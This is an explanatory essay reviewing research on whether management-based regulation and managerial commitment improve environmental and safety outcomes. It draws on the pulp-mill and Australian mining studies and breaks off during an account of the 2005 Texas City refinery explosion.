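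The accident reports that firms file under the EPA's programme provide much more detail. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis by Paul Kleindorfer of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities. He found that economic, regulatory and community factors all influenced rates of accidents and injuries. This helps explain why some plants have more accidents than others, but it doesn't show how many accidents the programme prevented, because all the plants in the data had to follow it and there was no similar group without it.

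Even a comparison of regulated plants can mislead, because regulators may supervise dangerous plants more closely. The most closely supervised plants could then have the most accidents even if supervision makes them safer.

The worst accidents are so rare that a large effect could go unnoticed for decades. Suppose each of 15,000 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year. Over ten years, that would produce 15 disasters on average. If a rule reduced the risk by 30%, the average would fall to 10.5. But even if the rule had no effect, ten or fewer disasters would occur in about 12% of decades by chance. A researcher who saw ten could not be confident that the rule had worked.

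After thirty years, the expected numbers would be 45 without the rule and about 31 with it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. But by then the plants, their equipment and the chemicals they use would probably have changed so much that it would be hard to attribute the difference to the rule.

Researchers can get larger numbers by counting small leaks and minor injuries, but this works only if these have the same causes as disasters, and often they don't. Gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but do nothing about a faulty pressure valve, and BP's Texas City refinery had a good record on personal injuries before the 2005 explosion.

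Firms also decide whether to report minor events. If a new rule makes a plant keep better records, its reported leaks may rise while its actual leaks fall. A similar problem affects pollution figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier version of Bui and Kapon's research, found that stronger monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

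Good evidence is also lacking outside chemical plants. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* concludes that little systematic research exists on how well different types of regulation work for different problems, and that claims about their advantages are too often anecdotal.

### What does an average effect say about commitment?

If a law like the one in Massachusetts reduces pollution, at least some firms will act on a plan without a legal duty to carry it out. Their managers may still not be committed to reducing pollution. A factory might put a lid on its solvent tank because the lid saves money, and its managers might never have thought about the tank until the law made them look. They might also expect the state to pass a stricter law if firms did nothing. Bui and Kapon list several other motives that researchers have suggested for voluntary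 improvements, including avoiding inspections, attracting customers who care about the environment and discouraging boycotts.

Some of Bui and Kapon's results help to separate these explanations. Technical advice led plants to reduce only chemicals that were not already subject to conventional regulation. Plants may have already looked for ways to reduce the regulated chemicals but overlooked cheap improvements elsewhere, which would fit the view that managers have limited attention. Filing fees and penalties for failing to report affected only chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. That looks more like calculation than commitment, since a manager who cared about pollution for its own sake would also have reduced the chemicals that were hard to monitor.

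A programme that seems to rely on planning and goals can also work partly through enforcement. Coglianese and Nash describe a study by Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson of the Clean Charles Initiative, in which the EPA set a goal for cleaning up the Charles River in Boston. The water became much cleaner, and Ray and Segerson argue that a major reason was that the goal led the government to focus its own inspections and enforcement on the river.

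Motives are even harder to infer when a rule requires firms to carry out their plans. One juice maker may install a pasteuriser because he worries about poisoning children, and another only because he worries about losing his business, but the illness figures will be the same.

An average also hides differences between firms. An average reduction of 60,000 pounds could mean that every plant cut its releases by about that much, or that one plant in ten cut them by 600,000 pounds and the rest changed nothing. In the first case, the law would seem to work under most kinds of management. In the second, the result might depend heavily on who was running those plants, or merely on which plants had the easiest reductions to find.

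## Why do firms under the same rules perform differently?

One pulp mill can pollute several times as much as another under the same rules. In the best-known study of such differences, the mills whose managers seemed most committed to protecting the environment generally polluted least, although regulation had already brought larger reductions across the industry. But the study covers only fourteen mills, and it cannot fully separate the effect of managers' commitment from the effects of their firms' money or pressure from neighbours.

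Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton published the research in a book, *Shades of Green* (2003), and a shorter article, *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003). They chose the pulp industry because its mills use similar processes around the world, keep detailed pollution records and attract close attention from regulators and activists.

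### The fourteen mills

Four of the mills were in British Columbia, four in Washington State, three in Georgia, two in New Zealand and one in Australia. The researchers chose eight for their location, three for their reputation for excellence, two because their reputation was average or worse, and one because its owner also ran two other mills in the study.

In 1998 and 1999 the researchers interviewed the environmental manager at each mill and, in most cases, the mill manager as well. For many mills they also spoke to head office, regulators or local activists. They then compared three measures of water pollution:

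- Biological oxygen demand (BOD) is the amount of oxygen that microbes use up as they break down organic waste in the water. Fish can suffocate if it is too high.
- Total suspended solids (TSS) is the amount of solid particles in the water.
- AOX measures chlorine-containing organic compounds, which form when a mill bleaches pulp with chlorine. It serves as a stand-in for dioxins, which are toxic and build up in the food chain.

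BOD and TSS figures were available for twelve mills and AOX figures for nine. The Australian mill sent much of its waste to a public treatment works, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

### What regulation achieved, and what it left

Pollution had already fallen sharply before the study. Across the industry, BOD per ton of pulp fell by 90% between 1959 and 1988. British Columbia's 22 mills cut theirs by 91% between 1990 and 1999, and their AOX by 83%. Kagan and colleagues attribute the largest reductions to expensive equipment that mills installed because regulators required it or were about to. The main examples were secondary treatment, in which bacteria digest the waste before it leaves the mill, and bleaching with chlorine dioxide instead of chlorine.

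These are before-and-after figures, and the first series begins more than a decade before American regulators made mills install secondary treatment. But the evidence that regulation caused the reductions is stronger than in most such comparisons, because the researchers could connect the reductions to particular machines and those machines to particular rules. Coglianese, discussing the study in *Building Better Compliance*, also stresses that the biggest declines were a response to regulation and not to community pressure.

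By 1998 all the mills were generally complying with their permits. Nine North American mills for which the researchers had permit limits discharged, on average, 38% of the BOD the law allowed. But large differences remained, even between mills in the same place.

| Jurisdiction | Mills with data | Lowest BOD (kg a day) | Highest BOD (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 4 | 993 | 2,549 |
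| Washington | 4 | 1,271 | 4,726 |
| Georgia | 2 | 2,367 | 4,663 |
| New Zealand | 2 | 1,600 | 4,917 |

Mill size did not explain the gap, since output had almost no correlation with BOD. Enforcement style did not explain it either. American regulators relied more on detailed rules and penalties, while those in Canada and New Zealand preferred to negotiate. Yet American mills were as likely to be in the dirtier half of the sample as in the cleaner half. Average BOD and AOX did not differ significantly between jurisdictions, and the only significant difference in TSS was between British Columbia and New Zealand.

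With two to four mills in each place, though, a statistical test would detect only very large effects. Shadbegian and Gray (2003), in *What Determines Environmental Performance at Paper Mills*, did find that local regulation affected air pollution from American mills. Emissions per unit of output were 43% lower in counties that failed federal air quality standards, where regulators are stricter. The pulp mill study therefore shows that mills can vary a great deal under similarly strict rules, but not that strictness is unimportant.

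Even within one state, regulators treated mills differently. Washington required two mills, which the researchers call TS and JF, to develop programmes for controlling dioxin. TS, which had good relations with the regulator, only had to submit an engineering report within 18 months. JF had to submit a preliminary report within six months, a detailed scope of work within eight and a final report within ten, and it needed the regulator's approval at the later stages. These permits were partly management-based because each mill wrote its own plan, which became binding once the regulator had reviewed it.

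### How managers differed

Kagan and colleagues used the interviews to judge each mill's "environmental management style". They looked at how actively managers searched for environmental problems and opportunities, how they responded to regulators and neighbours, and how thoroughly they had built environmental work into routines such as training and audits. They gave more weight to what managers had done in particular incidents than to managers' general statements of concern.

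The researchers could not agree on a numerical score for each mill, so they sorted the mills into types. An Environmental Laggard complies only to avoid costly enforcement. A Reluctant Complier tries to meet minimum standards but will take shortcuts unless someone is watching. A Committed Complier obeys the law reliably, usually with a margin of safety, but bases its environmental goals on the law. An Environmental Strategist goes further because it expects a long-term business benefit. A True Believer also gives moral reasons for its decisions and shares information more openly.

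None of the fourteen was a Laggard. Average pollution among the others was as follows, with AOX figures missing for some mills.

| Style | Mills with BOD data | BOD (kg a day) | TSS (kg a day) | AOX (kg a ton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Believer | 3 | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0.44 |
| Environmental Strategist | 4 | 2,304 | 3,439 | 0.46 |
| Committed Complier | 4 | 3,607 | 6,155 | 0.57 |
| Reluctant Complier | 1 | 4,726 | 7,212 | 3.49 |

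The correlation between style and BOD was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The article gives inconsistent correlations for the other two pollutants, but its data for individual mills yield 0.55 for TSS and 0.66 for AOX.

The AOX result depends almost entirely on JF, the one Reluctant Complier. Without JF, the AOX correlation among the other eight mills drops to about 0.07, while the BOD correlation is still about 0.70. JF also used a second, dirtier production process, so its BOD and TSS figures are the researchers' estimates of what it would have discharged using only the cleaner one.

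Some mills do not fit the pattern. IK, in New Zealand, was a True Believer but had the second-highest TSS in the sample. PW, in British Columbia, was only a Committed Complier, yet its BOD was almost as low as that of the cleanest mill. PW had a new treatment plant because Canadian regulators did not require secondary treatment at coastal mills until the 1990s, about twenty years after American regulators did. The timing of that rule may have affected PW's BOD more than its managers' attitudes did.

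Still, better equipment was probably not the more committed mills' only advantage. In interviews, their managers described paying closer attention to maintenance, training and small savings that also reduced pollution. Chemical spill records from the seven American mills fit this account. True Believers had no spills in 1998 and 1999, while Environmental Strategists averaged 1.5 a year and Committed Compliers 3.5. However, each of those averages comes from only two mills, and the Committed Compliers had no more large spills than the Strategists.

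A rough calculation shows the relative effects of regulation and management style. Suppose a mill's BOD discharge fell from 100 units to 10, in line with the industry-wide decline. The average True Believer discharged 64% less than the average Committed Complier, so a similar difference in style would remove about six more units, which is a small part of the original pollution but most of what was left.

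### The pressures on managers

Kagan and colleagues describe three sets of demands on a mill as "licences". The regulatory licence consists of the mill's legal duties, the economic licence is the need to earn an acceptable return, and the social licence is what neighbours, activists and the wider public will tolerate. Breaking one can affect the others. If a mill breaks its social licence, activists may organise a boycott or press for a stricter permit. A serious legal violation can make investors doubt the managers' competence.

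TS and JF were subject to the same state and federal laws but operated in very different communities. TS was in full view of downtown offices in a fairly large city, and its environmental manager met local groups two or three times a month. When a pipe burst and foam spread across the bay, the mill shut down, put a boom around the foam and called the regulators and the community. JF was the main employer in a small, remote town and had no regular contact with activists. It discharged nearly four times as much BOD as TS, although it belonged to a larger company with more financial resources.

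Managers responded differently to pressure. After Greenpeace activists hung banners on the headquarters of one mill's parent company, officials there said the protest had made senior managers rethink their approach and hire more environmental staff. A New Zealand mill, AT, responded to a Greenpeace campaign by seeking court orders against individual members and running its own publicity. It had the highest BOD and TSS in the sample.

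Cost limited what even the most committed managers could do. SH, a True Believer mill in British Columbia, invested $1 billion in new facilities and managed to bleach pulp without any chlorine compounds. But the paper was cream-coloured and more expensive, too few customers wanted it, and mounting losses forced the mill to resume using some chlorine. Other mills saw the attempt as a mistake to avoid. The researchers found few big investments that both paid for themselves and greatly reduced pollution, and they doubt that urging managers to do better could replace regulation. Regulation also gives a committed firm some assurance that its competitors will eventually have to pay for the same equipment.

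A later review, *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (2025), also attributes radical cuts in emissions to well-designed regulation and finds that community pressure, certification and self-regulation had only modest influence. This is compatible with the contrast between TS and JF, because community pressure could explain why one mill was cleaner than another without explaining much of the overall decline in emissions.

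Pulp mills are also large, conspicuous and long accustomed to regulation. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005) interviewed managers in electroplating and chemicals and found that fear of enforcement mattered far more to small and medium-sized firms than to large ones. The general presence of inspectors over the years mattered much more than any particular penalty. In a separate survey by the same team, which Coglianese describes in *Building Better Compliance*, only about 40% of managers had heard of a publicised penalty against a firm in their own state and industry. The balance between motivation and enforcement that held for pulp mills may therefore not hold for small food producers or metal finishers.

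### Does a formal system help?

A firm can have a complete set of environmental procedures even if its managers don't care whether anyone follows them. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) report that the pulp mill research found management style and motivation influenced environmental performance more than the formal management system did. They add that the research did not explore in any detail why a particular company develops a particular style.

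Style and system overlap in this comparison because routines such as audits and training counted towards a mill's style. A mill with a good working system would have received a better style rating partly for that reason. The finding is therefore most convincing as a claim that adopting a system on paper does little unless managers put it to use.

Larger studies of formal systems have produced mixed results. Gunningham and Sinclair cite some that found environmental improvements after firms adopted such systems and others that did not. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) found that every type of system was associated with better performance, and certified systems with improvement across more kinds of pollution.

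*Compliance Management Systems* (Coglianese and Nash, 2021) reviews research on the systems firms use to track their legal duties, assign responsibility for them and correct failures. The studies cover fields including environmental protection, workplace safety, finance, health care and aviation. Firms with certain types of system had fewer violations and managed risk better, but Coglianese and Nash call the effects "rather modest" and conclude that large organisations also need suitable attitudes, culture and information technology. In *Building Better Compliance*, Coglianese later wrote more cautiously that these systems have at most a small positive effect on compliance.

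He also cites Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, who studied nearly 275 companies that US authorities prosecuted between 2001 and 2018. They found no correlation between reoffending and a requirement to carry out audits or accept an outside monitor. Such requirements may do little, or prosecutors may impose them on the firms most likely to offend again.

Effects may be modest partly because many firms have a system mainly to satisfy the authorities. *Purpose Driven Compliance* (Martinez, 2026) argues that the threat of enforcement drives today's compliance programmes and that firms running them tolerate some misconduct.

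From 1991 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission encouraged businesses, and sometimes forced them, to set up internal programmes for obeying competition and consumer law. In *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen used answers to a postal questionnaire from 999 of the country's largest businesses to find out how far they had done so. The businesses returned the questionnaire between mid-2004 and mid-2005, according to Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect*.

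A sample of that size can reveal patterns that a study of fourteen mills cannot. But the survey relied on what firms said about themselves, and a company may report having a complaints procedure that nobody uses. Firms also said they worried a good deal about how customers, shareholders and employees would react if they broke the law. There was little evidence that these worries affected their conduct, though a perceived risk of complaints did affect it.

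### Separating commitment from results

The main difficulty in this research is that a good environmental record makes a mill's managers look committed. Someone who knows that a mill has had no spills may take its manager's account of staff training as proof of dedication, but dismiss the same account from a mill with a poor record as public relations.

Kagan and colleagues tried to prevent this by settling on their ratings before they analysed the pollution figures, which they had not yet obtained for some mills. All three researchers also had to agree on each mill's classification. These precautions reduce the problem but do not remove it. The researchers had chosen three mills because of their excellent reputations, and they rated managers partly on stories about past incidents, which favours mills that have performed well.

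Profits could also explain both a firm's style and its low pollution, since a profitable firm can afford a large environmental department and a new treatment plant. Among the pulp mills, owners with higher profit margins between 1990 and 1994 tended to have more committed managers at the end of the decade (a correlation of 0.62). Their mills also tended to have much lower AOX, and this correlation (0.96) was stronger than the one between style and AOX. With only fourteen mills, the researchers could not estimate the separate effects of profit, style and outside pressure in a single statistical model.

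Profit probably does not explain all of the difference, since two mills that struggled financially throughout the 1990s were True Believers with good or excellent records. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) also describe earlier research in which plants with the same owner tended to have similar compliance records, while the owner's size and profitability had no significant effect. Firms seem to differ in something other than money, but it could be shared expertise as easily as commitment.

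Comparing each mill with its own past removes the effect of some lasting differences between mills, such as location. Kagan and colleagues compared average and peak discharges of biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) and total suspended solids (TSS) from 1990 to 1999. Three mills run by Strategists or True Believers improved on all twelve comparisons, while three run by Committed or Reluctant Compliers improved on only three of twelve, and never clearly. But the researchers judged the managers' style at the end of the decade, so success may have made some managers more enthusiastic. The history of one mill, TS, is better evidence that management matters. It was just as visible to the city under its previous management but opened up to local activists only after the change. This is a single case, though, and the city was changing too.

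In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash measured how long each of about 3,700 American facilities under the Clean Air Act was out of compliance, rather than relying on interviewers' impressions. Some of the facilities had joined ISO 14001, an international standard that requires a facility to review its environmental practices, make a plan and assign responsibility for carrying it out. After accounting for each facility's past compliance and the possibility that better performers were more likely to join, Potoski and Prakash found that members complied better than they would have done outside the programme.

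This is stronger evidence that a formal system can help, though Coglianese and Nash report in *Motivating without Mandates* that voluntary programmes generally have small effects and work best when firms also face community pressure and the threat of regulation. The evidence about commitment is weaker because Potoski and Prakash did not measure it. Suppose a facility with a mediocre record appoints a manager who cares about pollution, and in her first year she fixes the leaks and applies for certification. The facility's past record would not reflect her arrival, so a statistical analysis could attribute her improvements to the certificate.

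Bennear's study of compulsory planning laws avoids part of this problem, but no law can assign committed managers to some plants and indifferent ones to others. To measure the effect of commitment more reliably, researchers would have to rate managers' commitment before the plants' results were known, then follow official pollution records for several years, including at plants where the manager changed but the equipment did not.

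## Does commitment at the top reach the people doing the work?

Executives can be committed to safety without changing much at their company's worst sites. The pulp study described each mill as having a single management style, but a large company has many sites and several layers of managers, any of whom can neglect a plan that head office believes in. Gunningham and Sinclair studied two Australian mining companies, one with committed executives and one with reluctant ones. At both companies, the worst mine scored about twice as badly as the best. They blame much of the gap on mistrust between miners and managers. Their evidence shows that mistrust and poor safety went together, but it is much weaker on whether one caused the other, and in which direction.

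### Two companies and thirteen mines

Australian mine workers died on the job at more than twice the average rate for all industries. Two of Australia's three mining jurisdictions required mines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking that the controls work. Large companies also imposed such systems on their own mines. Gunningham and Sinclair treat these company rules as an internal form of management-based regulation, in which head office takes the place of the government.

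The researchers visited 13 mines, most of them underground, for two days each. At a typical mine they interviewed about 12 people in private, from the general manager to crew members, with roughly equal numbers of managers and workers. They held 151 interviews at the mines and 12 with corporate managers, including chief executives. The companies, which remain anonymous, helped choose the sites. "Minerals Inc" had five mines in the study and "Coal Company" had eight.

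The researchers ranked Minerals Inc's mines using five years of figures on injuries that kept people off work, all recordable injuries and the company's own safety audits. They gave the latest year five times the weight of the earliest and combined everything into one score per mine. Senior managers' opinions of the mines and later audits by the company's international headquarters supported the ranking. The researchers ranked Coal Company's mines similarly, and its managers agreed about the best and worst but not about those in between.

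A mine with twice the score did not necessarily have twice the injuries, because audits check whether a mine follows the company's system. A mine that neglects the system gets a worse score even if nobody is hurt, so it is less surprising that the mines with the worst scores had managers who neglected it. The researchers also deliberately included both good and bad mines, so a random selection might have shown a smaller gap.

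### Minerals Inc

About seven years before the study, Minerals Inc's head office responded to disappointing safety results by writing standards for all its mines. Each mine had to run a management system, undergo audits and enter its safety tasks in a shared database. Managers also had to carry out "safety observations", watching people work and discussing how safely they did it. The board supported the programme, and senior managers regarded the company's rules as stricter than the law. Recordable incidents fell steadily, and some mines won industry awards. But three of the five mines did far worse than the other two, and the interviews pointed to three obstacles.

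The most damaging problem was mistrust, which was intense at all three low-ranked mines. Workers there thought safety procedures existed mainly to protect managers from blame, and they feared they might "get nailed for something" if they reported an incident. Some of the mistrust came from the industry's history of strikes, lockouts and fatal disasters, and from the company's more recent use of individual contracts to weaken the unions. Some came from incidents at a particular mine, which older miners still described to younger ones many years later. The mines with the worst relations also changed managers most often, so few managers stayed long enough to earn trust.

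The second obstacle was the position of the deputies, the lowest level of management in an underground mine. Senior managers rarely see the crews at work, particularly outside the day shift, and rely on deputies to tell them what is going on. But deputies come from the crews, work beside them all day and worry about losing their friends. Supervisors had also humiliated several deputies for safety decisions that reduced production, and one deputy said he would not let that happen again. A deputy who enforced the system risked criticism from both the crew and supervisors, so it was safer to do the minimum.

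Middle managers, such as shift supervisors and engineers, were the third obstacle. Many saw production as their real job and the safety system as extra paperwork. The system assigned them tasks and showed when those tasks were overdue, which some took as an attempt to control them. At the low-ranked mines, middle managers let overdue tasks accumulate, and some refused to report tasks at all. One mine manager complained that middle managers kept information to themselves because it gave them power.

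### Coal Company

Coal Company had grown by buying mines and leaving local managers to run them. By the time of the study it was too large for this, and its competitors had company-wide systems. New regulations also put more emphasis on such systems, and the authorities had begun to prosecute individual managers. Head office therefore started to introduce common standards, but without much enthusiasm. One corporate leader admitted that he quickly lost interest when he read charts of a safety system. Mine managers noticed, and one told Gunningham and Sinclair that the standards would make no difference at his mine.

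Even so, three of the eight mines were clear leaders, three were in the middle and two were laggards. The best ranked about twice as high as the worst. Managers at some mines thought their own safety arrangements were far better than anything head office could offer.

A mine could therefore do well or badly whether its company's executives were committed or reluctant. But the scores compare each mine only with others in the same company, so they cannot show which company was safer overall. Minerals Inc's executives may still have improved safety at all five mines without narrowing the gap between them.

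Coal Company's weaker mines had the same three problems as those at Minerals Inc, along with stronger pressure for production. Managers told crews to put safety first but pressed them harder to meet output targets. One mine required workers to complete a job safety analysis card, a short written risk assessment, at the start of each shift and before each new job. Workers said that managers didn't give them enough training or time to do this, and became angry if they stopped work to fill in a card. Miners commonly took a week's cards home and filled them in beforehand. An auditor who counted the cards would have found full compliance on paper, although nobody had checked the day's conditions before writing them.

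Some of these mines were also bitterly divided, which would have made it harder for people to pass on warnings. At one, managers had offered jobs to one group of miners before another, and the two groups refused to speak to each other. At another, the middle managers had almost no working relationship with the mine manager.

### Why a plan depends on honest reports

Head office can write a procedure for working under a weak roof, but only the crew knows that the roof moved this morning. For the procedure to work, a miner must report the movement, the deputy must pass the report on, and a middle manager must get someone to deal with it. Suppose a crew notices 100 such warnings in a year. If each of these three steps happens 80% of the time, the mine deals with about 51 of them. If each happens half the time, the mine deals with only 12 or 13, even if no one openly opposes the system.

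Missing reports can also make a dangerous mine look safe. In *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast* (2011), Gunningham and Sinclair examined in more detail five mines in one unnamed company, whose description closely matches Minerals Inc. The two safest mines had substantially more incident reports than the other three, especially of near misses (events that could have hurt someone but didn't). An executive who assumed that fewer reports meant a safer mine would have ranked the two safest mines last.

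Fear of blame can stop workers from reporting serious hazards. *A Cluster of Mistrust* (2011), another paper by the same researchers, describes a coal mine that used large mobile machinery. Workers there said they did not report "micro-sleeps", or briefly falling asleep on the job, because they thought they would be dismissed, even though the mine had a no-blame policy. Without these reports, managers could hardly reorganise shifts to prevent tiredness.

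The problem extends beyond mining. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. Gunningham and Sinclair argue in *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (2009) that mines may also withhold information from government inspectors once trust breaks down.

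Head office may respond to a poorly performing mine with more audits and closer supervision. In the two-company study, Gunningham and Sinclair argue that this can make matters worse, because people who feel distrusted comply only superficially or resist. In the ten-mine study, people at low-ranked mines resented the attention they got from head office, their resentment weakened the new safety measures, and the poor results brought more attention.

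But the five-mine study suggests that close supervision can also help. The two best mines enforced the company's system more strictly than the others. Their managers could not remove a safety task from the database until someone had dealt with it, and had to explain any delay at management meetings. They had far fewer unfinished tasks than managers elsewhere, and many said they supported the arrangement even though it made more work for them. They also had more authority and could expect support from above if they stopped production, whereas a deputy at a low-ranked mine might be held responsible for safety without either.

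### How some mines rebuilt trust

*A Cluster of Mistrust* covers ten coal mines in three companies, with 120 interviews at the mines. Gunningham and Sinclair chose five mines with good safety records and five with poor ones, and found six features that tended to accompany mistrust:

- an event that workers still resented, such as managers digging coal themselves during a strike
- a divided workforce
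- managers who said one thing about safety and did another
- a high turnover of senior managers
- managers who kept away from the workforce and seldom consulted it
- resentment of head office.

The three lowest-ranked mines had all six features, and the other two poor performers had four and five. None of the five safest had more than three. Gunningham and Sinclair suggest there is a tipping point after which workers dismiss even sincere efforts to improve safety. Ten mines are too few to establish this, and the researchers left out mines with middling records, which would show whether safety declines suddenly or gradually. They also drew up the list of features from interviews at the same ten mines, so it needs testing at others.

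The better mines in the two-company study show some of what managers can do. At one, the manager had shut down the whole mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Workers at good mines valued a prompt answer when they raised a concern, even if the manager explained that he would not act on it. Miners usually resent safety observations as a way of blaming them, but another mine succeeded with observations by involving a respected group of miners early, and they came to regard the programme as their own.

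The most dramatic recoveries are harder to copy. The two best mines in the five-mine study were once among the company's worst. After bitter disputes, the company closed both and made their workers redundant. It then reopened the mines with workers it had selected, including some former employees, preferring people who seemed sympathetic to management.

| Mine | Score (lower is better) | Background |
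|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | Underground; closed and reopened with a selected workforce |
| B | 62% | Surface mine; closed and reopened with a selected workforce |
| C | 77% | Remote; many workers came from farming and had no mining background |
| D | 96% | Managers had kept digging coal during a strike four years earlier |
| E | 98% | Ageing workforce that expected the mine to close |

The higher trust at mines A and B may therefore be due as much to who worked there as to how managers treated them. Gunningham and Sinclair acknowledge that these mines benefited from a fresh start, but they do not recommend the method, and in the ten-mine study they warn that it may create more mistrust. Removing the union does not seem to have been essential, since managers at one mine excluded people they saw as union hardliners, but managers at the other met the union regularly.

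Physical differences are another possible explanation. Mine B was the only surface mine of the five, and surface mining is arguably safer. Some mines also had newer equipment. Gunningham and Sinclair reply that the two best mines differed from each other as much as they did from the bad ones, and that both had performed badly before. The first point is fair, because mine A was underground and still ranked highest. The second is weaker, because reopening a mine can change more than its workforce. One mine in the ten-mine study, for example, reopened with a different access point.

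### Does mistrust cause accidents?

The mining studies cannot show whether distrust and high manager turnover led to poor safety or resulted from it, because the injury figures came from the years before the interviews. A serious accident gives workers good reason to distrust their managers, and a manager may lose his job over it. Gunningham and Sinclair had also ranked the ten coal mines before they interviewed anyone there, so knowing a mine's record could have influenced how they interpreted a complaint. In the pulp study, by contrast, the researchers rated managers before they analysed the pollution figures.

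Beus and colleagues used a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies, to examine whether "safety climate" affects injuries or injuries affect safety climate. Safety climate is how employees perceive their organisation's safety policies and practices. Some of the studies compared it with later injuries, and others with past ones. Past injuries predicted the climate of a group or workplace better than the climate predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite, with climate having a correlation of −0.33 with later injuries and −0.22 with past ones, but it mixed individuals' views with the shared views of groups.

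Beus and colleagues' findings leave room for climate to affect safety. Of the aspects of climate they examined, employees' perception of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably. He et al. (2019) note in *How is safety climate formed?* that several other meta-analyses also found that climate predicts safety. The most likely explanation is that mistrust raises the risk of accidents and accidents deepen mistrust. If so, the mining studies overstate how much safety would improve if a company restored trust and changed nothing else.

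A third factor might produce both. Managers at the lowest-ranked coal mines complained of fractured seams, high methane levels, poor equipment and less money. Gunningham and Sinclair did not check these claims independently. Corporate managers rejected the complaints, and one pointed out that his company's two safest mines had very different physical conditions.

Under-reporting, on the other hand, probably makes the gap between mines look too small. If workers at mistrustful mines hide some of their injuries, those mines are more dangerous than their scores suggest.

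Further papers by the same researchers add less support than independent studies would, because they use the same methods and probably many of the same mines. *Trust and Safety in the Coal Mining Sector* (2008), a report for the coal industry's research programme, also found that mistrust was usually deepest at the mines with the worst safety records. Like *A Cluster of Mistrust*, *Building trust* (2014), on how to overcome mistrust, draws on ten mines in three coal companies.

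### Could the system itself be at fault?

Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that the systems at Coal Company's weaker mines were sound and that the people who had to use them lacked commitment. But the miners who filled in their safety cards at home may have correctly judged that the cards were useless.

Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested similar cards at an Australian construction project with about 80 workers. The site's managers first enforced the cards, then made them optional, then banned them and finally made them optional again. During the first phase, the managers tried to give the cards the best chance of working by discussing their purpose with the workers, agreeing with them on three a day and offering a reward if everyone complied. Use rose from about 100 cards a month to 101 a day. It fell to about nine a day when the cards became optional and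 to almost none under the ban.

The researchers watched how carefully people worked in each phase and found no evidence that the cards helped. Most workers filled them in beforehand, often several at once, and one had completed a whole booklet. Many thought the cards were useful, but for other people or other jobs. The trial covered one site, measured behaviour instead of accidents and was too short to show whether people learned anything from the cards over time. Still, it suggests that more committed managers might have collected more cards at Coal Company without making the mine any safer.

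Another possibility is that head office left too much to each mine, and that detailed central rules would have worked better. Gunningham and Sinclair reject this, arguing that mines differ too much for one set of detailed rules. Their argument is reasonable, but they had no centrally controlled company for comparison.

Research on whole safety management systems does not settle the question. *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) searched for studies up to July 2004 and found only 13 good enough to use. The Institute for Work & Health called the results promising, but the review found too little evidence to recommend for or against any particular system. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination independently appraised the review and considered that conclusion fair. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational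 safety and health interventions* (2025), which covered workplace safety more widely, found 2,147 reviews of research, of which 53 met its criteria, and described the systematic ones as few, narrow in scope and uneven in quality.

Even good studies of safety management systems may not isolate the effect of commitment. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, lists explicit management commitment as a usual component of these systems, along with hazard identification and audits. If a company with such a system has fewer accidents, the cause may be the procedures, the commitment or the two together.

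Mining's overall record is a reason not to be too pessimistic about risk management systems. *Culture Eats Systems for Breakfast* reports that in New South Wales coal mines, the rate of injuries that kept people off work fell from 48.2 in 1997–98 to 21.4 in 2004–05, then levelled off at between 15 and 18 for the next four years. Companies can manipulate this measure, but Australian mining deaths, which are much harder to hide, also showed a large improvement. Gunningham and Sinclair's book *Managing Mining Hazards* (2012) reports that many people credit the systems for the coal industry's progress. These are before-and-after figures, so new machinery or other changes may explain some of the improvement. If the systems did cause much of the fall, they did so in an industry full of mistrust, and that mistrust would help explain why progress stalled and why some mines lagged behind.

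Gunningham and Sinclair could not say whether mining's history of conflict makes it unusual. Trust should matter more where a plan relies on people to report their own mistakes than where it relies on physical barriers, since a guardrail protects workers whatever they think of their manager.

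## Do boards, owners and executive pay affect safety?

Boards, owners and pay can affect safety even at a plant that must follow a management-based rule, because they determine how much the plant can spend and which results earn its managers a bonus. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 is the best-documented example. Studies of many firms also link short-term profit pressure with more injuries, but they don't clearly show which kinds of owner are safest.

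The mines Gunningham and Sinclair studied differed widely under the same executives, so a lot depends on the people at each site. But a site manager usually works within a budget that someone else sets.

### What the rule required at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery, the third-largest in the United States, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a second alarm failed. The liquid overflowed, forced open the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack into the open air. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 contract workers and injuring 180 people. All 15 were in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

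The PSM standard covered the unit because it held more than 10,000 pounds of flammable substances. In a 2007 report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, compared the refinery's practice with its duties.

| Main PSM duty | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Keep accurate safety information about equipment | Technicians had no current data sheet for the tower's level transmitter, and BP had not finished a required study of the relief system |
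| Analyse the hazards of each process | The analyses did not identify an overfilled tower as a possible cause of a release from the stack |
| Write operating procedures and keep them current | Staff had marked an outdated startup procedure as up to date |
| Train operators | The central training staff had fallen from 28 to eight |
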